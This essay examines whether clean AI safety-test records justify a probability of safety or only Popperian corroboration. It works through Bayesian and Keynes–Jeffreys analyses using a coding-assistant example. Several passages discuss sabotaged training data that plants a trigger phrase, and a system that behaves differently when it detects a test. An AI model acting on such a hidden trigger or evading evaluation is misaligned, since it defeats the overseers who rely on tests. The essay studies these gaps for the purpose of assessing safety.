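# Whether passed safety tests measure a probability of safety or a degree of corroboration

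## Passed safety tests and the two ways to read them

In a safety evaluation, developers or outside assessors give a system a series of tasks and check whether it does anything dangerous. Engineers tested reactor shut-down systems and flight software this way long before AI companies tested language models. Quite often the system passes every test, and the philosophy of science has two well-developed answers to the old question of what such a record justifies believing. The economist John Maynard Keynes and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys held that evidence makes a hypothesis probable to some degree, so a clean record makes it probable to some degree that the system is safe. The philosopher Karl Popper held that passed tests give a hypothesis only a degree of corroboration, which is an appraisal of how severely people have tested it and how it has stood up so far. He argued that this appraisal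 cannot be a probability.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case simple enough to try both answers on. An AI company has built a coding assistant and worries that it will write code with security holes because of a bug, sabotaged training data, or unintended goals acquired in training. The company gives it 1,000 test tasks and finds no vulnerable code in any of them. If the company deploys the assistant, it expects to use it 10,000 times. It is not obvious what the company may claim in its safety case on the basis of these test results.

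A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and other industries adopted them later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they presume the system unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A test record is evidence, so somebody still has to argue from it to the objective. AI companies are at an early stage with safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) on its most advanced models, and said it was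 still building towards full safety cases.

### Three claims that one record might support

The company could have any of these in mind when it writes "the assistant is safe":

1. On a stated range of use, the assistant's failure rate is below some figure.
2. The assistant has no dangerous fault or capability at all, so no task whatever would bring one out.
3. Deploying the assistant for its 10,000 uses is acceptable.

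The failure rate is the chance that the system fails on one demand (here, a coding task) drawn at random from a stated range of use. Sampling can support a claim about this rate, provided the company draws its tests from the same range of tasks that users will bring. Kaur (2026) argues for this condition in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If all the failures occur on a kind of task that the tests almost never include but users constantly bring, the system will pass the tests while its failure rate in use is close to one. Kaur also gives some evidence that tests differ from ordinary use. The paper compares two public collections of adversarial prompts (requests written to provoke harmful output) with 9,089 real user queries, and finds the prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur grants that ordinary queries are not attacks, so how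 much these collections differ from real attacks remains unknown.

The no-fault claim covers every possible task, including tasks nobody has thought of. One bad output refutes it, but good outputs can prove it only if every possible task has been tried. Bertolino and Strigini's *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* states this limit for software testing in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar point about stress tests of AI safety arguments, in which a red team (people playing the attacker) looks for a situation where the argument fails. Such tests are better at establishing vulnerabilities than guarantees, because an attack that nobody knew to try might have succeeded.

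Engineers have a practical reason to want the no-fault claim all the same. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, set it out by asking for the chance that a program gets through T independent demands without failing. If f is the program's failure rate supposing it has a fault, then

P(no failure in T demands) = P(no fault) + (1 − P(no fault)) × (1 − f)^T

As T grows, the last factor shrinks towards zero, leaving only P(no fault). How soon this happens depends on the application. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 30 years, or 60 in total, has a 94% chance of never failing if its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. An airliner type might make 3.6 million flights, and a failure rate of 1 in 10 million gives it about a 70% chance of no failures. For a car model making three billion trips, even a rate of 1 in a billion gives only a 5%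 chance. Even if the company knew the coding assistant's failure rate to be exactly 1 in 1,000, it should expect ten vulnerable outputs in 10,000 uses, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000.

So a low failure rate is quite different from an absence of faults, and long service requires something closer to an absence of faults. Testing is still useful when confidence in the design is high. Bertolino and Strigini recall that engineers first delivered the Space Shuttle's software with a bug that would occur more than once in a hundred start-ups, and that the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system contained a defect certain to make the mission fail, although developers had built both for very high reliability. A single realistic test is enough to reveal a fault as bad as Ariane's.

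The deployment claim depends on how much harm is tolerable, which no test log contains. Writers on AI safety cases usually express this limit as a probability. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, ask developers to argue that the chance of a catastrophe during a deployment is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse outcomes. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concerns a coding agent much like the one here, and its top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. A clean test record can provide at most part of the support for such a claim. Feakins and colleagues make a comparison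 with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development rather than because they didn't crash in tests.

### From the record to a probability

A failure rate is a frequency, which anyone could estimate by running many tasks and counting the failures. The hypothesis that the assistant is unsafe has no such frequency, because this particular assistant either has the fault or lacks it, however many times it is run. When the company gives that hypothesis a probability of 50%, the figure expresses how far the available evidence supports it, or how confident the company is in it. Frequencies can still inform the figure. Bertolino and Strigini suggest asking how many similar programs from the same company turned out to be free of defects, though they concede that there are usually too few comparable programs to provide strong evidence.

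The probability of a claim before the test results come in is its prior, and its probability once the results are taken into account is its posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them. For the hypothesis that the assistant is unsafe, it can be written in terms of odds:

odds of unsafe after passing = odds of unsafe before × P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe)

The vertical bar means "supposing that". P(pass | unsafe) is the miss rate, the probability that an unsafe system passes the test. *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) uses the complementary quantity, "testability", the probability that a program with a fault fails a test.

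Kovařík and colleagues work through an example with a prior of 50%, or even odds, that the assistant is unsafe. They suppose that a safe assistant never fails a test and that an unsafe one fails each test with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. An unsafe assistant then passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Multiplying the even prior odds by this probability gives odds of about 1 to 23,000 that an assistant that passes every test is unsafe.

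With even prior odds, the miss rate and the posterior are almost equal here, so they are easy to confuse. If the company had started out thinking that 999 out of 1,000 such assistants are unsafe, the same tests with the same miss rate would leave about a 4% chance that this one is unsafe. Bertolino and Strigini object to methods that certify software by the chance that a faulty program passes the tests, because those methods ignore how common faulty programs were in the first place.

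The assumed 1% failure rate for an unsafe assistant matters even more. The table varies only that rate, keeping the even prior and the 1,000 clean tests.

| An unsafe assistant fails on | Miss rate of the 1,000 tests | Posterior probability of unsafe | Vulnerable outputs to expect in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
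| 1 task in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 task in 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

By the last row, the company has learned almost nothing from the tests about whether the assistant has a fault. A system that fails often in use can also have a miss rate near one, if it behaves differently under test. Kovařík and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until it ended. More tests of that kind would not have revealed the cars' higher emissions in normal driving.

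The table also shows that odds of 1 to 23,000 look like overwhelming support for the no-fault claim only because the original calculation assumes that every unsafe assistant fails about once in a hundred tasks. The tests themselves bear only on whether the assistant fails that often, and the assumption excludes any assistant with a rarer fault. Kovařík and colleagues call this the naïve safety case, and they value the calculation mainly because it makes such assumptions explicit.

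### The two readings

On the probability reading, the company may infer a probability of safety from passed tests if it states a prior, including a prior for rare faults, and a miss rate for each kind of fault. It may then report in the safety case how probable it is, on the evidence, that the assistant is unsafe. For Keynes and Jeffreys, this figure is a logical probability, the degree to which evidence supports a statement. A critic who rejects the inputs can redo the calculation with others. These inputs can be hard to supply. Ladkin (2005), citing a result of the software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, warned that anyone who hopes to become confident through testing that software fails less than once in a million hours must already have that confidence before the tests begin.

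On the corroboration reading, the company may write that the no-fault claim has survived 1,000 attempts to refute it, but it must also say how hard the attempts were. The miss rate matters here too. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses a standard from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, under which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have found a flaw if there were one. The company's tests meet that standard for an assistant that fails once in 100 tasks, but fall far short of it for one that fails once in 10,000. The safety case can report both facts, but it may not state a probability that the assistant has no fault. Popper believed he had "a mathematical refutation" of every theory that equates corroboration with probability, and he named Keynes and Jeffreys among those who held such theories (quoted in Vincent,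 *Corroboration and Probability*, 1963).

The rule is easy to break once corroboration has a number. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary* (2026) studies a set of Popperian instructions for AI coding agents. An agent following them designs severe tests for its own answer and reports a score for how well the answer survives. It must not paraphrase a score of 0.95 as 95% confidence that the answer is correct, because the score is "not a probability of correctness". The agent accepts even an answer that scores close to 1 only tentatively, because the next test may refute it.

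A supporter of either reading can therefore accept the whole test log and every miss rate in the table. They disagree about whether anything in the record shows how likely this assistant is to be unsafe. A decision to deploy seems to need that probability, because it can be multiplied by a loss. Kaur derives the usual rule, which is to deploy when the odds that the system is unsafe are no greater than 1 to L, where L is the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. At odds of 1 to 23,000, the company may deploy unless the loss from an unsafe deployment would be more than 23,000 times the loss from delay. If unsafe assistants fail once in 1,000 tasks, the odds are about 1 to 2.7, and the same rule forbids deployment even if the first loss is only three times the second.

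A corroboration report can't be used for this calculation. Multiplying the loss by 0.05 because the survival score was 0.95 would give a meaningless figure, since the missing 0.05 is not the chance of anything going wrong. This seems a serious weakness in a document meant to inform a decision, and defenders of Popper have to say what a decision-maker should use instead. The probability reading has a problem too, because the company could do its multiplication only after supplying an even prior and a 1% failure rate for unsafe assistants, and neither number came from the 1,000 tests.

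## The probability reading of Keynes and Jeffreys

A critic could fairly ask whether the company's even prior is just a guess. Keynes and Jeffreys thought a prior could be more than that. They held that a body of evidence, including the evidence available before the tests, supports a claim to the same degree no matter who assesses it.

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, describes probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion, and compares it to distance. A claim is probable only in relation to some evidence, just as a place is three miles away only in relation to another place. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, explains the view by comparison with deductive logic. Whether premises entail a conclusion does not depend on anyone's opinion, and Keynes holds that how probable they make it does not either.

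On this reading, "The assistant is 99.9% likely to be safe" is incomplete until the company adds "on this test record and this background knowledge". A later failure would not show that the completed statement was wrong. Keynes discusses a formula of Fermat's, 2^(2^a) + 1, which gives a prime number when a is 1, 2, 3 or 4. When a is 5, it gives 4,294,967,297, which is 641 × 6,700,417. In testing terms, the formula passes four times and then fails. Keynes was inclined to think that the four successes had still given people some reason to accept the formula, but only if it already had some probability on other grounds.

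### Keynes's conditions for pure induction

That proviso comes from a short proof about what Keynes calls pure induction, where the support for a generalisation comes only from the number of instances that agree with it. Let p₀ be the prior probability of the generalisation, and let qₙ be the probability that n instances in a row would agree with it even if it were false. After n agreeing instances, its probability is

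pₙ = p₀ / (p₀ + qₙ × (1 − p₀))

For a test record, qₙ is the miss rate of the whole set of tests, so this is Bayes' theorem again in a different arrangement. Every new pass raises pₙ, unless the earlier passes already made that pass certain. But a probability can keep rising for ever without reaching even one half, so Keynes asks what would carry it towards certainty. He proves that two conditions are enough:

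- The generalisation has a finite prior probability, meaning one that exceeds some fixed number above zero, and this comes from a source other than the instances.
- If the generalisation is false, each further instance has at least some fixed chance of going against it, however many have agreed so far.

If that fixed chance is ε, then qₙ is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

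The company needs some reason apart from the passes to think that the coding assistant might never write vulnerable code. If the assistant does have a fault, every test must also have a real chance of exposing it, even after a thousand passes. Kovařík and colleagues assumed this when they gave every unsafe assistant a 1% chance of failing each test. The Volkswagen diesels did not meet this requirement, because the tests had no chance of exposing their fault (ε was zero).

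Keynes held that new instances are valuable only because they may differ from the old ones in some respect that turns out to matter. He attributed the strength of the evidence for Newton's theory more to the variety of circumstances in which its predictions came true than to their number. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, running one task twice adds nothing, and a thousand slightly reworded requests for a login form add only a little. Kaur found that adversarial prompts resemble one another far more than real queries do, so on Keynes's account a record built from such prompts is weaker than its length suggests.

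Even varied tests help only if similar cases behave similarly. Keynes points out that prediction would be impossible if very small differences between things led them to obey quite different laws. Scientists usually assume that each part of a situation makes its own contribution and keeps making it when the surroundings change. Software doesn't have to work this way. For example, the company worries about sabotaged training data, which a saboteur could use to train the assistant to write secure code unless the task contains a particular phrase. Two tasks that differ by three words could then get opposite results. Conventional programs have a similar problem when a single input value leads into a faulty branch.

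Keynes suggested that induction is legitimate where all the facts in question follow from a finite number of basic constituents and laws. A trained network arguably qualifies, since a finite list of numbers fixes how it responds. But this requirement is weak, because a prior of one in a billion is finite in Keynes's sense, and a thousand passed tests will still leave the probability small.

### The rule of succession

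The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had tried to do without any special grounds for a prior. Suppose the company knows nothing about the assistant's failure rate f, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A system with failure rate f passes n independent tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of f is 1/(n + 1). For one more test the average is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the chance of n + 1 passes by the chance of n passes gives Laplace's rule of succession:

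P(next test passed, after n passes) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 1,000 passes the rule gives 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. Keynes was scathing about the rule. He wrote that "No other formula in the alchemy of logic has exerted more astonishing powers", since people had used it to establish the existence of God from total ignorance and to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

The rule gives much lower probabilities for long runs. The probability that the next m tests will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the assistant, this means an even chance of another 1,001 clean results in a row, and only about a 9% chance of 10,000.

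As m grows without limit, the chance falls to zero, so on a uniform prior the claim that the assistant never fails has no probability at all. The same result appears if one looks at the failure rate directly. After n passes, the probability that the rate is below some value b is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. With 1,000 passes this gives:

- 63% for a rate below 1 in 1,000
- 0.1% for a rate below 1 in a million
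- about one in a million for a rate below 1 in a billion
- zero for a rate of exactly zero

The last figure was zero before the tests began, because a uniform distribution over a continuous range assigns probability zero to any single point. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior, so any number of passed tests would leave it at zero.

A finite range of tasks does not help much. Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, credits the philosopher C. D. Broad with seeing that if a class has N members and a sample of n are all alike, Laplace's assumptions give a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 1) that the whole class is alike. On these assumptions, an assistant that has passed 1,000 tasks out of a possible million has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. Jeffreys gives the example that if he had seen one in a thousand of the feathered animals in England, and all of them had beaks, Laplace's theory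 would give a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that all feathered animals in England have beaks. He remarks that this "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* explains that the uniform prior amounts to denying without evidence that any general law is ever true, even though the prior looks neutral.

### A lump of probability on the simple law

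Broad's argument led Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch to a remedy, which they worked out in the early 1920s. They set aside a lump of prior probability for the general law itself, and spread only the remainder over the other possibilities. If the company puts a lump of size c on "the failure rate is exactly zero" and spreads the rest evenly from 0 to 1, then

P(never fails, after n passes) = c(n + 1) / (c(n + 1) + 1 − c)

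This follows because an assistant that never fails is certain to pass all n tests, while the others pass them all with an average probability of 1/(n + 1). For the 1,000 clean tests, the results depend heavily on c.

| Lump on "never fails" | Probability that it never fails, after 1,000 passes | Chance that the next task fails | Chance of 10,000 clean uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
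| 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 in 11,000 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 |

With a lump of 0.5, the formula reduces to (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the same as Laplace's rule. After 1,000 clean tests both give 0.999, but here that is the chance that the assistant will never fail, whereas for Laplace it was the chance that it would pass the next test. A reader of a safety case that reports "0.999 after 1,000 clean tests" needs to know which of these the company means.

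Jeffreys put lumps of prior probability at both ends of the range, one for "all members have the property" and one for "none do". A single pass rules out the possibility that the assistant always fails. He conceded that the best size for the lumps "is not clear". Putting a quarter of the prior probability at each end would make a generalisation as likely as not after one favourable instance. He thought this not unreasonable, but found that very small classes needed larger lumps.

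The table also shows that Keynes's condition was stronger than necessary. If a faulty assistant may have any failure rate, then after n passes its chance of failing the next test is 1/(n + 2), which has no fixed floor. The probability of "never fails" still approaches certainty, but more slowly. A faulty assistant's chance of passing 1,000 tests is about 0.001 here, compared with 0.00004 when the floor is 1%.

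The result depends on how the rest of the prior is spread, as well as on the size of the lump. Spreading the rest evenly from 0 to 1 implies that half of all faulty assistants fail on more than half of their tasks. Developers would notice an assistant like that well before any formal safety test. If earlier checks have left only faults that show up less than once in 1,000 tasks, and the company spreads the rest of the prior evenly over that range, a lump of 0.5 rises to only 0.61 after the same 1,000 passes, and a lump of 0.01 to less than 0.02.

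### What could justify a lump for a trained system

The figure of 0.5 comes from Jeffreys (1935), who asks in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* whether two populations have the same proportion of members with some property, and gives "the same" a prior of one half. He reasons that when a question comes with no further information, the alternatives stated in it have equal prior probabilities. He adds that this prior is only a formal way of saying that we do not know, not an estimate of how often such hypotheses turn out to be true.

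Keynes had already attacked the logician W. S. Jevons for a similar assumption, that any unexamined hypothesis is as likely as not. Keynes's objection has merit for safety claims. Peden describes how neutral logical priors on several separate hypotheses can imply a very definite opinion about their combination. If reviewers list ten independent kinds of security hole and, knowing nothing about any of them, give each an even chance of being absent, the claim that all ten are absent has a prior of 1 in 1,024. If everything else stays the same, 1,000 clean tests raise that probability to 0.49, compared with 0.999 when the question was not divided.

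This did not trouble Jeffreys, who wrote that it "should be a platitude" that the answer depends on the question as well as the observations. He may be right about scientific papers, but in a safety case this dependence lets whoever words the question choose the answer.

Jeffreys has a better argument for giving a law a lump of prior probability than the argument from ignorance. If someone records the position of a falling body at several moments, the familiar law s = a + ut + ½gt² may fit every observation. So will infinitely many other laws, made by adding a term that is zero at each of those moments, and these laws disagree about what the body will do next. Physicists choose the simplest law, and Jeffreys insists that they do so because it is the most likely to predict correctly, not merely because it is convenient. A theory of inference has to allow for this, so he adopts what he calls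 the simplicity postulate: "Any clearly stated law has a finite prior probability". The law then keeps an appreciable posterior probability until there is definite evidence against it.

The law "this assistant never writes vulnerable code" is short, and it is clear enough if we agree on a definition of vulnerable code. But "this assistant never writes vulnerable code unless the task mentions a certain phrase" is just as clear, and there is one such law for every phrase. Thousands of clean tests without the phrase fit both laws equally well. Jeffreys would treat the exception like the extra term in the falling-body formula, as a complication that nobody has reason to take seriously yet. Sabotaged training data gives us a reason, because somebody may have added the exception and chosen the phrase so that ordinary tests would miss it.

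A claim can also be simple to state without the system being simple enough to make it true. Jeffreys took the lump to be the probability that a class is uniform "on account of some general rule". A short shut-down routine that engineers have proved correct has such a rule behind it, so a large lump seems reasonable there, with the remaining doubt mostly about the proof and the hardware. Training a network on many examples rewards good results on those examples. The company wants to find out whether training also gives the network a rule that secures good results on every other task, so it can't assume such a rule to justify a lump.

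A track record might be a better basis for the prior. The statistician Karl Pearson complained that if chemists had solidified hydrogen once, Laplace's rule would give only a two in three chance that the same process would work again, which no chemist would accept. He proposed counting kinds of phenomena instead of single events. If every process scientists have studied so far has followed a routine, a new one probably will too. Jeffreys takes up the idea, saying that if half the cases already examined obeyed a law, that is adequate ground for a prior of one half in the next case. Bertolino and Strigini reason the same way when they suggest counting a firm's defect-free programs.

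Jeffreys also saw the weakness. Each earlier "routine" was itself an induction from a limited number of observations, and nobody could have established any of them without a lump of prior probability to begin with. The problem is acute for software, because nobody can list AI assistants known to be free of faults, only assistants in which no fault has been found yet.

The record can count against a new system more easily than for it. Suppose the company has released twenty assistants and all of them eventually wrote vulnerable code. Laplace's rule, applied to assistants instead of tasks, gives a chance of 1 in 22 that the next one never will. After 1,000 clean tests, that probability rises to 0.98 if the company spreads the rest of its prior evenly over all failure rates. If the twenty earlier assistants all failed less than once in 1,000 tasks, and the company confines the rest of its prior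 to that range, the same tests raise the probability only to 0.07. The first figure would then be a poor use of the record, because the earlier assistants are evidence about how often a faulty assistant fails as well as how many assistants are faulty.

A lump of 0.5 for a trained assistant therefore looks hard to defend, and even 0.01 needs an argument. Zero is not obviously safer, because a company that adopts it has decided in advance that no test record could count in favour of the claim. Popper nevertheless argued that zero is the right value for any universal law. Some later methods are meant to avoid the choice by requiring only part of a prior.

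### Weight of argument

Suppose reviewers are assessing two assistants. Nobody knows anything about the design of Assistant A, so the reviewers follow Jeffreys and give it a lump of 0.5. It passes nine tests. The reviewers have long experience of products similar to Assistant B, which justifies a lump of only 0.01, and it passes 1,000 tests. If the remaining prior is spread evenly, the formula gives both assistants a probability of 0.91 of never failing.

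Few people would treat these two results as equivalent. Keynes had a name for what differs between them. The *weight* of an argument is the amount of relevant evidence behind it, whichever way that evidence points. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but on his account it always adds weight. Speaking metaphorically, he says that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence and probability measures the difference. (I. J. Good's "weight of evidence" is something else, a measure of how strongly the evidence favours one side.)

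If A has a fault, its expected failure rate after nine passes is 1 in 11. Since the probability that it has a fault is 0.09, the chance that its next task fails is about 1 in 120. For B the corresponding chance is about 1 in 11,000. A safety case that reported only the shared figure of 0.91 would omit this ninety-fold difference in immediate risk.

Keynes was unsure what to do with the idea. It seems sensible to collect more evidence before acting, but at some point more evidence isn't worth the trouble, and he could find no principle for deciding where that point is. He called this "a very confusing problem", and anyone deciding whether 1,000 safety tests are enough still faces it.

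Later writers have also doubted whether new evidence always adds weight. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, imagines an urn with 100 tickets, ten of them blue, so the probability of drawing a blue one is 0.1. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets is between 0.2 and 1. You now have more information but a vaguer idea of what to expect. A company would be in this position if it finished its tests and then discovered that most customers would use the assistant on old banking software, which the tests had barely covered.

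Peden develops a measure from the philosopher Henry Kyburg that allows for such cases. Kyburg expresses probabilities as intervals, and Peden defines weight as 1 minus the width of the interval. In the urn example, the weight starts at 1, because the probability is exactly 0.1, and drops to 0.2 when the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.

### The paradox of ideal evidence

Popper thought that the amount of evidence was a fatal problem for anyone who treats probability as a degree of rational belief. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) reprints the argument, which Popper published in 1958. If nobody has tossed a penny, the probability of heads on some future toss is 1/2. If someone then tosses it a million times and reports about 500,000 heads, which is ideal evidence that the coin is fair, the probability of heads on that future toss is still 1/2. Since the report leaves the probability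 unchanged, Popper says, it must count as irrelevant, and a million observations justify the same degree of belief as none. He called this the paradox of ideal evidence and thought it insoluble within the theory.

Keynes had in effect answered the charge of irrelevance in 1921. He defined relevance so that evidence still counts as relevant when its favourable and unfavourable parts cancel out. For example, half a million heads favour heads on the next toss, and half a million tails count against it. Together they leave the probability of heads unchanged but greatly increase the weight of the evidence.

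Stigler replies that a Bayesian who knows nothing about the coin starts with a whole distribution over its possible rates of heads, perhaps a uniform one, and not just with its average, 1/2. After the million tosses the average is the same, but the distribution has shrunk to a narrow peak. Stigler thinks Popper was attacking a Bayesian who looks only at averages, and that no serious Bayesian did so.

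The American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage made the point to Popper by letter within weeks, using bets on more than one toss. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 after the ideal evidence but should not be 1/4 before it, because someone who starts with that figure treats the tosses as independent and would never learn anything from them. A uniform distribution over rates of heads gives 1/3 before the evidence.

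Philosophers now often discuss this in terms of resilience, the degree to which a probability would stay the same given new evidence. With no earlier tosses to go on, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 1/2, and ten heads in a row would raise it to 11/12. After a million tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the same ten heads would raise it from 1/2 to only 0.500005.

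Peden offers another solution, which represents probabilities as intervals. If someone with no evidence about the penny can say only that the probability of heads lies between 0 and 1, the weight on Kyburg's measure is 0. If the million tosses narrow the interval to between 0.499 and 0.501, the weight rises to 0.998. Both intervals are centred on 1/2, but they represent different states of knowledge.

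Popper answered that statistical effects in physics have nothing to do with anybody's knowledge or belief, but he did not address Savage's criticism, and he reprinted the argument in 1959 essentially unchanged. The replies do seem to show that the paradox is not a refutation. But they all require reporting something more than the probability of a single event, so Popper was right about anyone who reports only that, whether for his penny or for assistants A and B.

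### Whether every probability has a number

The intervals reveal a disagreement between Keynes and Jeffreys that affects what a company may write down. Keynes held that many probabilities have no numerical value. He thought numbers could be assigned mainly when the evidence favours no member of a finite set of alternatives over the others, as with the faces of a die. In other cases one can say only that one conclusion is more probable than another, and sometimes not even that. If one new fact supports a conclusion and another counts against it, he says, there may be no answer to whether the conclusion has become more or less probable. A company that collected 1,000 clean test results and then learned that some of its training data came from an untrusted source could be in this situation.

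Jeffreys rules out incomparable probabilities with his first axiom, that on given evidence any proposition is more probable than another, less probable or equally probable. He then assigns numbers by a convention that gives the larger number to the more probable proposition, and regards the numbers as a convenience for using mathematics. He notes that Keynes later gave up the idea of incomparable probabilities in an essay on the philosopher Frank Ramsey. MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Logic and Scientific Inference* lists Keynes among the influences on Wrinch and Jeffreys, but Jeffreys pointed out that his first two papers with Wrinch had appeared before Keynes's book, and traced the resemblance between their work and Keynes's to the lectures of the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson.

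A strict follower of the early Keynes might be able to say only that the 1,000 tests made the no-fault claim more probable than it was before. That is probably true, but it doesn't provide a number to multiply by a loss when calculating an expected loss. Jeffreys's approach always provides one, but it requires choosing how much prior probability to place on the no-fault claim.

Neither Keynes nor Jeffreys meant personal belief by probability. For Savage, a probability is one person's degree of confidence, which must be consistent with their other degrees of confidence but need not match anyone else's. If two reviewers read the same file on the assistant and give the no-fault claim priors of 0.5 and 0.01, Savage can call both rational, whereas Jeffreys would say at least one has made a mistake. He lists the usual reasons people disagree about probabilities, all easy to imagine in a company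 reviewing its own product: they have different information, they have estimated badly, or they want a particular answer.

The logical reading therefore commits a safety case to a stronger claim. A company that reports a personal probability tells the regulator how confident it is, and the regulator may be less confident. If the company instead reports a logical probability, it claims that the evidence supports its figure for everybody, so it must give the regulator a public reason for the lump of prior probability. If the only reason for a lump of 0.5 is that nobody knew any better, the regulator can fairly treat the resulting 0.999 as the company's own opinion.

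## Popper's argument that corroboration is not a probability

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, an enlarged translation of his 1934 German book, Popper (1959) recommends asking what tests a hypothesis has withstood instead of how probable it is. His original account of testing requires no prior, so the company and its regulator would have no prior to dispute.

Popper uses the degree of corroboration to describe how well a hypothesis has stood up to tests, given the observations that people have accepted up to a certain date. If a reproducible observation contradicts the hypothesis, the degree is no longer positive. Otherwise, it depends on how severe the tests were. Severity depends on how testable the hypothesis is, meaning how many possible observations would contradict it. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) compares assigning this degree to grading students who have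 sat some easy examinations and some hard ones. He doubted that a numerical grade would ever matter in practice, but admitted that his distrust of examination marks might bias him.

Agreement with the observations is not enough to corroborate a hypothesis, because anyone can invent one that fits them. For example, the company's record perfectly fits the hypothesis that the assistant writes secure code for these 1,000 tasks and vulnerable code for all others.

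A large number of agreeing observations is not enough for strong corroboration either. Popper compares "All crows are black" with the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron. People have presumably seen far more black crows than they have measured that charge, yet Popper judges Millikan's hypothesis to be better corroborated. Nearly every possible instrument reading would conflict with an exact value, so each measurement puts the hypothesis at serious risk of refutation. Popper adds that the first few passes count for much more than later ones, unless the later ones come from a new field of application. Keynes also valued the variety of observations above their number. The company's thousandth web form would therefore add next to nothing, while its first task in medical-device firmware might add a good deal.

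A corroboration report needs a date because it covers only the tests done so far. If the assistant fails a test next month, it will still be true that it had passed 1,000 tests by today. Keynes's probabilities are relative to evidence in much the same way, so this does not distinguish corroboration from probability. For Popper, after a reproducible failure, later passes cannot make a hypothesis's degree of corroboration positive again. He does allow a different but similar hypothesis to be corroborated, so a patched assistant could have its own record.

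Finally, the tests must be sincere attempts to find a failure, a requirement that Popper thought no formula could express. Suppose the assistant had failed 30 tasks out of 1,030, all of them involving file uploads, and the company then claimed only that the assistant was safe for tasks without file uploads. The other 1,000 results all agree with this narrower claim. Keynes held that it makes no difference whether someone proposes a hypothesis before or after examining the instances, and he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Batens takes Keynes's side in *Some proposals for the solution of the Carnap-Popper discussion on 'inductive logic'*, finding it unacceptable that a hypothesis should be worth less only because somebody formulated it later. But Popper seems to be right about the file uploads, because the company would have made an exception for whatever kind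 of task failed and so was bound to end up with a claim that agreed with the remaining results.

### Turning a test record into a ratio

Popper also considers several ways of getting a probability from the record by counting. He mostly has in mind the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wanted to reduce the probability of a hypothesis to a frequency.

The simplest way to assign a probability to a hypothesis is to take the share of observations that agree with it. If an assistant wrote vulnerable code on every second task, the claim that it never does so would have a probability of 1/2, even though the claim would be false.

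Another way is to divide the number of tests passed by the number of tests not yet attempted. Popper remarks that this ratio can be calculated precisely and is always zero. A universal hypothesis has infinitely many possible tests, and people can only have carried out finitely many. For the coding assistant, 1,000 passes divided by the 10,000 planned uses would be 0.1, but divided by all the tasks anyone could ever set, they would be practically zero. Neither ratio measures how likely a fault is.

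A third proposal counts hypotheses instead of observations. If a quarter of the hypotheses in some collection have turned out false, each member gets a probability of 3/4. Popper points out that even the members already known to be false get this probability. A company would make the same mistake if a quarter of the assistants in its catalogue had failed safety tests and it gave every assistant, including those, a 75% chance of being safe.

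These objections do not apply to Keynes or Jeffreys, who never proposed to find the probability of a law by such counting. Popper has three other arguments that do apply to them.

### Zero probability for universal laws

Popper argued that every universal law has a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. The claim "This assistant never writes vulnerable code" is such a law if it covers an unlimited number of tasks.

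1. The law amounts to an endless list of claims, one for each task, that the assistant handles that task safely.
2. Before any tests, each claim on the list has the same probability, and it is less than 1.
3. In the absence of evidence, the claims are independent, so the truth of one does not change the probability of another.
4. The probability that the first n claims are all true is therefore the probability of a single claim multiplied by itself n times, which shrinks to zero as n grows.
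5. A claim with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero on any finite evidence.

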